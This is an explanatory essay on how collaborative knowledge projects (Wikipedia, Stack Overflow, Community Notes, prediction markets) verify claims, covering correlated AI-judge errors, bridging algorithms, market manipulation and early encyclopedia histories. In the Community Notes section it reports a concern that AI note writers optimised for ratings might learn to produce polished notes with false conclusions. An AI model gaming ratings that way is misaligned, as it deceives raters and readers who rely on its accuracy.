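# Why some collaborative knowledge projects survive, and what that implies for AI-assisted verification

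## How four kinds of crowd project decide what is true

A collaborative knowledge project is a website or service on which many people, most of them unpaid and strangers to one another, produce information that a wider public uses. The best known is Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions, and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add context to misleading posts. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, also count, because the betting price serves as a shared estimate of how likely an event is, even though traders want money and write nothing.

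In all four kinds of project, contributors rule on claims, rather than an editor-in-chief. A contributor is anyone who writes, edits, rates, votes or trades, and each project has its own way of turning many contributions into one verdict. The differences matter more now that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an encyclopedia paragraph or a software fix in seconds. Somebody still has to verify the claims, which means checking them against evidence and recording a verdict that others can rely on.

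To compare the four kinds of project, suppose a rumour spreads that Latchkey, a fictional password manager, stores its users' passwords in an unencrypted file, so anyone who copies the file can read them.

### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and on most pages readers see the new version at once. Checking happens afterwards, when another editor may improve the change, restore the earlier wording, or object on the article's talk page, where editors argue until they reach a rough consensus. Volunteer administrators can lock pages and block accounts, and an arbitration committee takes up conflicts between editors. The History of the Web, in a 2017 account of the encyclopedia, describes most of these arrangements as improvised, with the founders setting a few basic guidelines and users working out the rest as they went.

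Much of the arguing is about sources. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may not add a statement, even one they are sure is true, until a reliable source has published it. Whoever adds or restores a statement must show that a source directly supports it, and anyone may remove a challenged statement that lacks a citation. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, the burden shifts somewhat to anyone who wants the statement removed, who must name a specific problem with it. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to cover the significant views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, whatever the editors themselves believe.

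A programmer who has opened Latchkey's password file and read the passwords in it cannot report this on Wikipedia. She cannot cite her own blog post either, unless she is an established expert whose work in the field has already been published by independent publishers. If a reputable newspaper covers her finding, any editor can add a sentence and cite the newspaper. If the company's denial gets similar coverage, it belongs in the article too. Journalists and researchers judge what is true, while Wikipedia's editors decide which of them to trust and how much space to give each view.

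A manipulator can therefore target either the sources or the article itself. Latchkey's maker could place a favorable story in an outlet that editors trust. Or its employees could edit the article under pseudonyms, deleting the sentence and wearing down anyone who restores it. If this gave them lasting control of the article, it would be a small-scale example of capture, in which a small group gains lasting control of a project's rules or verdicts.

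### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, a programmer posts a question, others post answers, and readers vote each post up or down. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, but voters may prefer another, sometimes because the accepted one is out of date. In February 2026, 21 users earned a badge for an answer that scored more than twice as high as the accepted one (Stack Overflow, 2026).

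Votes also determine who runs the site. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the edition of the software that companies use internally, lists the points. An upvote on a question or answer earns its author 10 points, an accepted answer earns 15, and a downvote takes away 2. Users also lose 1 point when they vote down somebody else's answer. Points unlock powers, and users at the top levels have many of the same tools as moderators. On the public site, users long needed 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, until Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for people below those thresholds.

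One of the powers is closing a question. According to Stack Overflow, five votes close a question in the company edition. Nobody can then answer it, but users can edit it and vote to reopen it. For years the public site closed questions that asked for opinions or had no single right answer. In February 2026 it began to accept them from everyone. That year's redesign went further and alarmed many experienced users, who thought it ended closing altogether. *I'm Jody, the Chief Product and Technology Officer at Stack Overflow* replied that the site would keep deleting unhelpful posts but had to stop treating closure as the default remedy.

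The Latchkey rumour would arrive here as a practical question about how a user can check whether the program encrypts its password file. A good answer contains a few lines of code that open the file and print its contents. Any reader with the program installed can run the code and see the result without relying on a newspaper report, which is a stronger kind of evidence than Wikipedia can accept. But readers can also vote without running the code. A confident wrong answer may collect points early, and a right answer about version 3 may stay on top long after version 4 has changed the file format. People with several accounts can vote for their own answers. Experienced users can also close the question before anyone has tested the claim, perhaps for good reasons such as keeping the site tidy.

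### Community Notes

Suppose someone with a large following on X posts that Latchkey leaks every password and that people should delete it today. Contributors to Community Notes, ordinary X users who have signed up, can propose a note, which is a short, sourced correction or addition. One of them might write that version 4 does encrypt the file and link to an independent security audit. The general public can't see the note yet. Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and may tick reasons such as "Incorrect information".

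X scores these ratings with a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) explains. The algorithm infers who usually disagrees from how people rated earlier notes, without asking about their politics. Meta's *Community Notes*, which introduces a similar program on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, says that program also looks at whether people rate things differently over time. A note with fewer approvals spread across several camps can therefore succeed where a note with many approvals from one camp fails.

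A note that passes counts as helpful, and X shows it with the post to all users. According to X, its staff cannot edit notes, and a post with a note stays up unless it breaks X's rules. A post's author who objects to the note can request additional review.

The verdict on Latchkey thus comes from raters agreeing that the note is helpful. That is close to agreeing that it is true, but raters may approve a well-written note without opening the audit. Organised groups can also try to move the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that reached helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra, the account whose post it corrected, then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down. After about a day, the note lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but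 ordinary ratings can also change a note's status.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome. On Polymarket, a large market that runs on cryptocurrency, a share pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a share costs 62 cents and a trader believes the outcome has a 75% chance. She expects the share to pay 75 cents on average, a gain of 13 cents, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is only 50% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and people read 62 cents as a probability of 62%. This reading is approximate because fees, caution and how much money traders have also affect the price.

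Someone must eventually make an official decision on how a question turned out. This decision, called resolution, determines who gets paid, and the need for it limits which questions a market can use. "Does Latchkey store passwords unencrypted?" would not work because it has no deadline and no agreed judge. "Will Latchkey's maker confirm by 30 June that version 4 stored passwords unencrypted?" would work, but if the company stays silent until July, "No" wins even if version 4 did store them unencrypted. Polymarket warns its traders that a market's title describes the question, while the written rules define how it resolves.

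Under Polymarket's rules, resolution begins when someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. An objector must post an equal bond, which sets off a new round of proposals. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to a debate of 24 to 48 hours and then to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token issued by UMA, the outside system Polymarket uses to settle questions. A disputed resolution takes four to six days. The bonds make careless claims expensive. Under an earlier version of the rules, a proposer who won the vote also collected half of the challenger's bond.

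Polymarket says anyone can propose, but OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, a security review of newer software that links the two systems, describes controls that let administrators restrict proposals to an approved list. Some markets on cryptocurrency prices skip the whole procedure. Software compares the average price at the start of a period with the average at the end, so no person has to interpret anything.

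The Latchkey market produces two verdicts, a price beforehand and a resolution at the end, and a manipulator can attack either. Someone with enough money could buy "No" shares to make the rumour look unlikely while reporters are quoting the odds, though this costs money if better-informed traders bet against them. Someone with both a large bet and many UMA tokens could vote for the outcome that pays, which can turn a losing bet into a winning one.

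### Three kinds of success

People who call one of these projects a success may mean different things. They may mean that it survives, attracting enough contributors to keep working. They may mean that it reaches correct verdicts and that readers see them in time. A correct note about Latchkey does little good if raters approve it a week after everyone has read the post. Or they may mean that it resists manipulation, and keeps giving honest verdicts when somebody is trying to distort them. A project can be accurate for years without this resistance if nobody has had a reason to attack it.

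A project can have any one of these without the others. Nupedia, the expert-written forerunner of Wikipedia, put each article through a seven-step review that would have been hard for an outsider to corrupt, but after about a year it had published fewer than two dozen articles. A captured project can keep many loyal contributors while its articles mislead readers.

People arguing over Stack Overflow's health easily confuse survival with accuracy that reaches readers. Programmers asked about 207,000 new questions there in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a fall of more than 99%. The company's senior vice-president of community answered such reports in October 2026, arguing in a post excerpted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that critics had mistaken a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of the knowledge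 itself. The reply has a point about accuracy that reaches readers, since the old answers still exist and people still use them, often through AI tools. The question counts, however, measure survival. An archive can outlive the community that wrote it, but without new questions it will contain little about next year's software.

### Where AI can enter

AI can take over or assist the work at four places: writing, checking, judging, and answering readers directly.

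The most obvious use of a language model is writing. It can draft the sentence about Latchkey for Wikipedia, the code for Stack Overflow or the note for X, where automated accounts called AI note writers already propose notes for people to rate. This makes drafts easier to produce, but reviewing capacity, the human attention available to check them, stays about the same. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, list overloaded raters among the risks of their proposal.

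An AI checker would instead open the security audit and report whether it supports the note's claims. A person would still make the decision, but with better information. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system argue against a note and another defend it while a human rater weighs the arguments. This help could make raters rely less on how persuasive a note sounds, but the checker can make the same mistakes as an AI that wrote the note.

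Judging means that the AI system's own rating, vote or resolution counts towards the verdict. Li and colleagues rule this out for Community Notes. They would let both people and machines write notes but leave all rating to people, because they argue that public trust in a note depends on who evaluated it and hardly at all on who drafted it. This argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if an AI judge were more accurate than the raters. In practice, though, checking is hard to separate from judging, because raters who always follow an AI checker's advice let it decide the verdict even if the rules stay the same.

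The remaining entry point is a chatbot, where a worried Latchkey user can get an answer without visiting any of the four projects. Stack Overflow has built one into its own site. According to Stack Overflow (2025), AI Assist draws on community answers first, uses a language model to fill the gaps, and lets readers put the question to people if the reply falls short. Chatbots elsewhere may not offer that option, even when the answer originally came from Stack Overflow. The reader may still get a good answer, but the project loses a visitor who might have posted a new question, voted down an outdated answer, or noticed that the code no longer works on version 4.

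## Theory: when many judgements are better than one

Each of the four projects combines many people's judgements in the hope that the result will be more reliable than one person's judgement. How well this works depends on how people's mistakes are related. The bridging algorithm and the betting market are two ways of dealing with mistakes that people share.

### Averages and shared mistakes

Suppose 100 people each estimate what percentage of Latchkey's users still run version 3, and a typical estimate misses the true figure by 10 percentage points. If their errors have unrelated causes, the high guesses largely offset the low ones, and the average of all 100 typically misses by about 1 point.

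But some of the 100 may have read the same out-of-date blog post and so err in the same direction. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, which is 0 when knowing one person's error doesn't help you guess another's, and 1 when everyone is wrong in the same way. Errors with a positive r are called correlated errors, and adding more judges does not cancel them out.

The effect on the average follows from a short calculation. Let s² be the variance of one estimate, meaning its average squared error. The variance of the sum of n estimates has n terms of size s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of size r × s², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average:

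variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second part shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first stays the same. With r = 0.2 and 100 people, the bracket comes to 0.208, so the crowd is about as accurate as 1/0.208, or 4.8, independent judges. Its average will typically miss by 4.6 points, compared with 1 point if all 100 people were independent. Recruiting a million people would only reduce the miss to about 4.5 points, because the crowd can never be more accurate than 1/r independent judges, which here is five.

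*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for yes-or-no votes, with p(1 − p) in place of s², where p is the chance that one voter is right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time, and a majority of five only 68%. The "worth five judges" figure comes from the variance, so it does not translate exactly into how often a majority is right, but shared errors still remove much of the advantage of a large crowd.

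A crowd's estimates can vary widely without being independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes the spread of a crowd's estimates from the weak correlation between members' errors that makes crowds useful. For example, people's guesses about version 3 might range from 20% to 60% even if they all rely on the same inflated download figure.

Many copies of one AI model are close to the worst case for combining judgements. Asking the same model a question 100 times averages out the randomness in its answers, but a misreading of the question will probably recur in most of them. Even models from different sources share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have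 produced fewer than one such item.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure: a panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 independent ones. A unanimous verdict is still much weaker evidence than it looks. The same study compared two judges built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained identically except for the random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. If the errors of all such judges were as correlated as those two judges' errors, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than three independent judges. Exact copies of one trained model would presumably do worse.

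Mixing models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but the evidence on how much it helps is divided. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted a similar pattern for model families but did not find it consistently, although one dataset showed it clearly. More worrying for the long run, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Better checkers may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

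*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Fifteen models answered multiple-choice legal questions, and when several got one wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but that comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because identifying the best model requires an answer key.

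A team building a panel of AI checkers therefore gains little from a tenth model that reads the same security audit as the other nine. It could gain much more from a checker that installs Latchkey and opens the password file, even if that checker ran on the same model as the others, because it would bring different evidence.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Taking sides is a large source of correlated error among human raters. People who share a political outlook tend to like the same notes, so a hundred approvals from one side may contain little more information than a handful. The bridging algorithm tries to estimate the part of people's ratings that comes from this shared outlook and remove it.

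Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method when X was still Twitter and Community Notes was a pilot called Birdwatch. The pilot's first rule had simply recommended notes if at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful". The replacement predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

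A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "not helpful" as 0 and, in later versions, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. Leniency is a rater's tendency to approve of notes whatever they contain. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. Multiplying the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note's quality is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The software estimates all these numbers together, looking for the set that best reproduces the actual ratings.

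Two invented notes show how this works. Let the overall mean be 0.2 and everyone's leniency 0, with one rater at viewpoint +1 and another at −1. Both raters approve the first note, so its quality and viewpoint must satisfy

0.2 + quality + viewpoint = 1

0.2 + quality − viewpoint = 1

The only solution is a quality of 0.8 and a viewpoint of 0. Only the rater at +1 approves the second note, so the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 0. That note then has a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5.

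Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note at a quality of 0.40, and *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the same figure for X's core scorer today. A note's viewpoint must now also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must meet further requirements, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The first note would meet both the quality and viewpoint thresholds, but the second would not.

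More approval from raters on one side would not raise the second note's score. Suppose 100 raters at +1 approve it and two at −1 reject it. A quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 still reproduce all 102 ratings exactly, so the score stays the same even though 98% of raters liked the note. It would have easily passed the pilot's old 84% rule.

The real calculation is less tidy than these exact solutions because it also has to handle notes that few people have rated. For these, the software uses regularisation, a penalty on large values that prevents extreme estimates based on little data. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squares of the mean, leniency and quality terms, plus 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on quality five times the penalty on viewpoint because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing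 a good one.

The difference in penalties matters most when only one camp has rated a note. If every rater so far is at +1 and all of them approve, any quality and viewpoint values that add up to 0.8 explain the ratings equally well, so the penalties determine the split. With equal penalties, the lowest-penalty split would be 0.4 for each, which would put the note at the threshold for publication without a single approval from the other camp. The actual penalties give about 0.13 for quality and 0.67 for viewpoint, so the note stays hidden.

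Regularisation also makes the quality bar partly a test of volume. Laprevotte calculates that every note in effect starts out with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note with k real ratings, whose average after allowing for leniency and viewpoint is a, receives a score of

a × k/(k + 8.97)

The first invented note, with its two approving raters, would score about 0.15 instead of 0.8. It would need nine such ratings to reach 0.40, and a note averaging 0.5 would need 36. This holds back many decent notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that were waiting for more ratings and met all the core scorer's other conditions, and found that a third had a high enough average and only needed more ratings. Since late 2025, X has run a second scorer that can publish some notes with fewer ratings.

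A "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note has a viewpoint of 0.4 and a score of exactly 0.40, and a rater with a viewpoint of +1 and a leniency of 0.1 marks it helpful. The formula already predicts a rating of 0.7 from her before it considers the note's quality, so her approval adds evidence of only 0.3. This pulls the average down, and the note falls below the threshold for being shown. Discounting predictable approval is reasonable given the algorithm's purpose, but it is harder to defend hiding a note because someone rated it helpful.

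### Agreement and truth

Bridging relies on the two camps making different mistakes. When they do, a false claim that appeals to one side will usually annoy the other, so approval from both is good evidence that a claim is true. But suppose somebody forges the audit that says Latchkey encrypts its password file. The forgery looks professional, nobody on either side opens the file, and both raters approve the note that cites the audit, so the false note earns 0.8. A true note that embarrasses one camp may get 0.3. In the formula, "quality" means approval that viewpoint and leniency cannot explain, which is the same as truth only if raters can recognise truth and care about it.

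The algorithm may also miss some disagreements because it places raters on a single line of viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues left out a second line because it barely improved predictions, cutting the error on unseen ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. But their data came from a small American pilot, and raters elsewhere may be divided along several lines. Latchkey's loyal customers might include people from both ends of the political line, and the algorithm could mistake their joint approval of a flattering note for agreement between opponents.

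Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the selected notes informed people. In their final survey, people who saw such a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. This is encouraging, since contributors had picked the posts as potentially misleading. But the survey measured persuasion, and a convincing false note attached to a true post could also score well. Li and colleagues worry that AI note writers trained to win high ratings might learn to exploit this gap between persuasion and accuracy by producing polished notes with an impressive set of sources and a false conclusion.

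The rules for choosing raters can make matters worse. In the 2022 version, the software dropped raters whose early ratings had matched a note's provisional status less than 66% of the time. X later tied the right to write notes to a similar record of agreement. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules treat consensus as a stand-in for truth. In the paper's model, contributors weigh their private beliefs against the penalty for disagreeing with the consensus, and those in the minority have the most reason to conform. In X's data, ratings from the minority side drifted towards the majority after the change. A rater who guesses what others will say makes the ratings more correlated and adds very little information. The paper proposes giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent once the model has allowed for their viewpoint, even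 if they often dissent.

### A market that pays for corrections

An average gives equal weight to the person who opened Latchkey's file and the person who guessed. A market lets the person who checked bet heavily and gives the guesser a reason to stay out. But an ordinary market needs two people who want to bet against each other, and on an obscure question the one person who has checked may find nobody to trade with. The economist Hanson proposed market scoring rules in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* to solve this problem of thin markets.

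A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to whatever then happened. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turns this into a market by letting anybody replace the current forecast. Whoever does so will receive the score of the new forecast and must pay the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, the net payment at resolution is

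b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a number the sponsor chooses to set the size of the stakes.

Suppose a sponsor runs the market on whether Latchkey's maker will confirm the flaw by 30 June, with b = 100 dollars, and the forecast is 50%. A rival company wants the flaw to look likely and pushes the forecast up to 80%. A trader who knows that 50% is right then moves it back.

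| Trade | If "Yes" | If "No" | Average if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival moves 50% to 80% | +$47.0 | −$91.6 | −$22.3 |
| Informed trader moves 80% to 50% | −$47.0 | +$91.6 | +$22.3 |

The same trade can be described as buying "Yes" shares like Polymarket's. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the pricing formula, b × ln(e^(q/b) + 1), where q is the number of shares sold so far and the market starts at 50%. To raise the price from 50 to 80 cents, the rival must buy about 138.6 shares, which cost $91.6. Shares with a true 50% chance of paying are worth $69.3, so the rival overpays by $22.3. The informed trader can expect to collect that sum by moving the price back to 50 cents.

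The rule also rewards honesty. A trader who thinks the chance is p and sets the forecast to x expects to earn, apart from a fixed amount, b × (p × ln x + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)). This is highest when x equals p, so she does best by entering what she believes. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states that this holds only if the trader is indifferent to risk and considers only the current trade. A trader who plans to trade again might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting them.

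The arrangement costs the sponsor little, and the possible loss is capped. Each payment cancels most of the one before, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* puts the maximum loss at b × ln n for n equally likely outcomes, which is $69.3 in the Latchkey market. Raising b to 1,000 would increase the cost of the rival's push from $91.6 to $916, but it would also increase the sponsor's maximum loss to $693.

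### Whether manipulators can improve a price

The $22.3 is the basis of an argument that manipulators can make prices more accurate. If manipulators lose money to whoever corrects them, their presence makes it more profitable to know the right answer, and more people may take the trouble to find it out. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader cares about the price itself as well as about profit. The other traders do not know this manipulator's target price, but they know roughly what to expect and allow for it, so the average target has no effect on prices. The manipulator still buys and sells in ways they cannot predict. The more unpredictable this trading is, the more traders can gain from being informed, and average accuracy can rise.

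*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares manipulators with "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. According to the post, markets with more noise traders generally have more accurate prices, because noise traders' losses pay for other people's research.

The argument holds only if informed traders can find the error in time and have enough money to correct it. Hanson (2007) notes that people stop moving a forecast when further bets would expose them to more risk than they want. In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could destroy the information in prices. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment on the same question in live markets.

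*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with 100 ordinary traders and one very rich one, or "whale", who always overvalues the outcome. Each ordinary trader receives a noisy signal of the true probability, updates a private estimate, and places orders based on her budget, her appetite for risk and the gap between her estimate and the price. When the whale's estimate was 10 percentage points too high, the price error became meaningful once the whale held about 40% of all the money in the market.

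The mathematics behind the simulation is simple. Each trader's order is roughly proportional to her budget times the gap between her estimate and the price, and the price stops moving when the orders cancel out. If the other traders are right on average, this happens when

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

A whale with 40% of the money who believes the probability is 80% when it is really 50% therefore moves the price to 62%. For the whale in the simulation, whose belief is off by 10 points, the formula gives a price error of only 4 points. The 40% figure is thus not a safe limit in general, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold varies with the settings. The formula has no threshold, and a whale with a more extreme opinion could distort the price as much with less money.

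Other traders' habits affect how long the error lasts. Smart and colleagues let traders "herd", treating the market price as evidence and blending it into their own estimates. After a whale with 30% of the money had distorted the price, mild herding made little difference to the recovery. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and began to swing back and forth. Stubborn traders, who were slow to accept new information, also delayed the correction.

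Well-informed traders in the simulation earned more when a whale was present, which supports part of Hanson and Oprea's argument. The simulation cannot test the rest, because the number of traders and their expertise are fixed from the start, so nobody can respond to the easy profits by joining the market or doing more research. The simulation is probably the better guide to the first hours after a large bet on a small market. Hanson and Oprea's model fits a market where people expect manipulation and have time to prepare for it.

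Both rely on traders whose errors are not all alike. Smart and colleagues assume independent signals, and when they gave every trader a bias in the same direction, the price became less accurate. In their formula, the price settles near an average of traders' beliefs weighted by their money. If 400 small accounts together hold 40% of the money, use the same AI model and make the same mistake, they would therefore distort the price as much as a single trader with 40% who made that mistake, even if no one intended to manipulate it.

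A market has one advantage over bridging when almost everybody has been fooled. If the forged Latchkey audit convinces all the other traders, the one person who opens the file can still make money by betting against them, whereas on Community Notes she would cast a single vote. But her profit depends on how the question resolves, and the executive who decides whether to confirm the flaw could buy "No" shares and keep quiet. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses markets in which some traders help decide the event they are betting on.

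A dishonest resolution reverses the incentives. If the rival can make the market resolve to "Yes" whatever happens, the first column of the table always applies. The rival then earns $47.0 by distorting the forecast, and the informed trader loses $47.0 by correcting it. Traders who suspect this will bet on who controls the vote instead of on whether Latchkey's maker will confirm the flaw.

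## Case histories: encyclopedias that grew and encyclopedias that stalled

Averaging, bridging and betting all need a crowd, and most projects never get one. Benjamin Mako Hill noted in his 2013 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production*, that the vast majority of such projects never attract even a second contributor. He later told the University of Washington (2025) that founders open their projects to anyone, but in most cases hardly anyone joins.

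Online encyclopedias can help explain why some collaborative knowledge projects survive, because several groups tried roughly the same thing within a few years of each other and only one of their encyclopedias became enormous.

### Eight attempts at one idea

*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2013) compares Wikipedia with seven other English-language projects. Hill recorded 11 interviews, mainly with the projects' founders and typically about an hour and a half long, and read some 3,000 pages of archives. In a talk on early results, also called *Almost Wikipedia*, Hill (2011) described the eight as the full population of such projects. This breadth is the study's main strength, since most explanations of Wikipedia look only at Wikipedia.

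The dates below come from *The contribution conundrum*, Nieman Lab's 2011 report on that talk. Many of the details come from *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia*, a chapter of Joseph Reagle's 2010 book about Wikipedia.

| Project | Dates | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpedia | 1993–94 | Anyone submits articles, and independent groups give the good ones seals of approval | Never left the planning stage |
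| Distributed Encyclopedia | 1997–98 | Authors host their own articles, and a central index links them | Little more than a manifesto |
| Everything2 | from 1998 | Signed pieces on any subject, with votes and points | A lasting but small community |
| h2g2 | from 1999 | A guide to everything, named after *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and backed by the BBC | A lasting but small community |
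| The Info Network | 2000–03 | An encyclopedia-like site by the teenage programmer Aaron Swartz | Closed |
| Nupedia | 2000–03 | Volunteers write, experts review | About two dozen articles |
| GNUpedia | 2001 | Single-author articles across the web, with a central index | No working system |

Two of the seven fit the label "failed predecessor" poorly. Richard Stallman's free-software organisation, GNU, announced GNUpedia a day after Wikipedia opened, although Stallman had drafted the plan in 1999. The Info Network was partly the work of a child, Aaron Swartz. According to *Aaron's first wiki concept* (2013), it made him a finalist in a programming contest at 13.

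Everything2 and h2g2 also survived, since volunteers kept writing for them for years. Hill set out to explain why Wikipedia grew so much larger, and a project can last a long time without growing that much.

### Nupedia and its wiki

Nupedia is the most instructive of the seven because the same two men started both it and Wikipedia. In early 2000 Jimmy Wales, part-owner of the web company Bomis, hired Larry Sanger, who was finishing a doctorate in philosophy, to run a free encyclopedia. Sanger believed that a project open to everybody needed expert managers and an unusually strict process. His 2005 memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, describes the seven steps he agreed on with an advisory board, mostly volunteers with PhDs. An editor assigned the topic, then found a lead reviewer. The draft next went through the lead reviewer's review, an open review, a lead copyedit and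 an open copyedit before final approval.

Nupedia's first article, on atonality in music, came out in the summer of 2000. By November, Nupedia had published only two full-length articles. Wales later told a magazine that the project had spent more than $250,000 over 18 months and published 12 articles. Sanger puts the number at just over 20, which is still around $12,000 each.

By early winter 2001, Nupedia had approved about 25 articles, and Sanger vaguely recalls more than 150 other drafts at various stages, so about one in seven had finished the process. This can happen even if no single step is very hard. If each of seven steps lets 76% of drafts through, about 15% pass all seven. This calculation is only an illustration, since some of the unfinished drafts were presumably still moving forward.

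Sanger learned about wikis almost by chance, when a friend described them over dinner on 2 January 2001. A wiki is a website whose pages visitors can edit in their browsers. The programmer Ward Cunningham had built the first one in 1995. On 10 January Sanger proposed adding a wiki to Nupedia as a source of drafts, the best of which would enter the regular review. Nupedia's contributors didn't want their encyclopedia associated with it, so the wiki opened at its own address on 15 January, under the name Wikipedia.

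Wikipedia had 200 articles after a month. In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, Sanger reports 6,000 articles on 8 July and 13,000 on 4 October, an increase of about 80 a day. At that rate, Wikipedia added as many articles every eight hours as Nupedia ever approved. The comparison overstates Wikipedia's advantage because it sets rough drafts against reviewed articles, and Sanger calls many of the early drafts "basically garbage".

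That summer he gave Nupedia a second wiki, the Nupedia Chalkboard, which staff would manage closely. It went largely unused. The public already had Wikipedia, and most of Nupedia's reviewers saw no need for a wiki. So wiki software alone cannot have been enough to attract contributors, even with the same organiser and subject matter.

Sanger blames Nupedia's failure on neglect, not on snobbish experts, the usual explanation. He says that funding ran out after the dot-com crash, that he was running two encyclopedias at once, and that the board accepted a two-step review too late. Bomis laid him off soon afterwards, and when Nupedia's server crashed in September 2003, nobody restored it. Neglect is a fair explanation of Nupedia's last two years, but not of its first. In 2000 the project had Sanger's full attention and, for part of the year, an assistant whose only job was recruiting. By that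 December, he and Wales had concluded that the seven-step review would be too slow. Sanger also concedes that expecting volunteers to work patiently through such a complicated system was a clear mistake.

His other correction matters more for Hill's comparison. Nupedia had recruited about 2,000 people to its mailing list by the time Wikipedia opened, and Sanger thinks they are a large part of why Wikipedia took off so quickly. The other projects in the study had no similar group of people who already wanted to write an encyclopedia.

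### Hill's four propositions

Hill's 2011 talk offered four reasons why people joined Wikipedia and not the other projects. One was that everyone already knew what an encyclopedia looked like. Several earlier founders had wanted to invent something new, and one told Hill that his project was going to be "an exploration". *The limits of volunteerism and the gatekeepers of Team Encarta* (Fernandez, 2020) describes the confusion this could cause, based on Fernandez's time as a volunteer editor on Everything2. Because the site was about everything, newcomers were unsure what to write, and one of its longest-running disputes was over the merits of a nonsense poem about a McDonald's dessert.

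Nupedia was the most conventional of these encyclopedias, yet it stalled, so a familiar goal clearly wasn't sufficient. It is also hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of usefulness. Encyclopedias may have settled on short, neutral, factual articles because readers find them useful, in which case people might have flocked to Wikipedia even if they had never seen an encyclopedia.

The second proposition was that Wikipedia's founders worried about content, while those of the other projects worried about software. According to Nieman Lab, Wikipedia was the only one of the eight projects that didn't build its own technology. Several people worked on GNUpedia's infrastructure, but nobody worked on its articles. One founder had assumed that writing was the community's job, "but there was no community". *Wikimania 2012* (2018), a viewer's notes on a later talk by Hill, mentions a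 project that had 200 people and three competing versions of its software but never produced more than test content.

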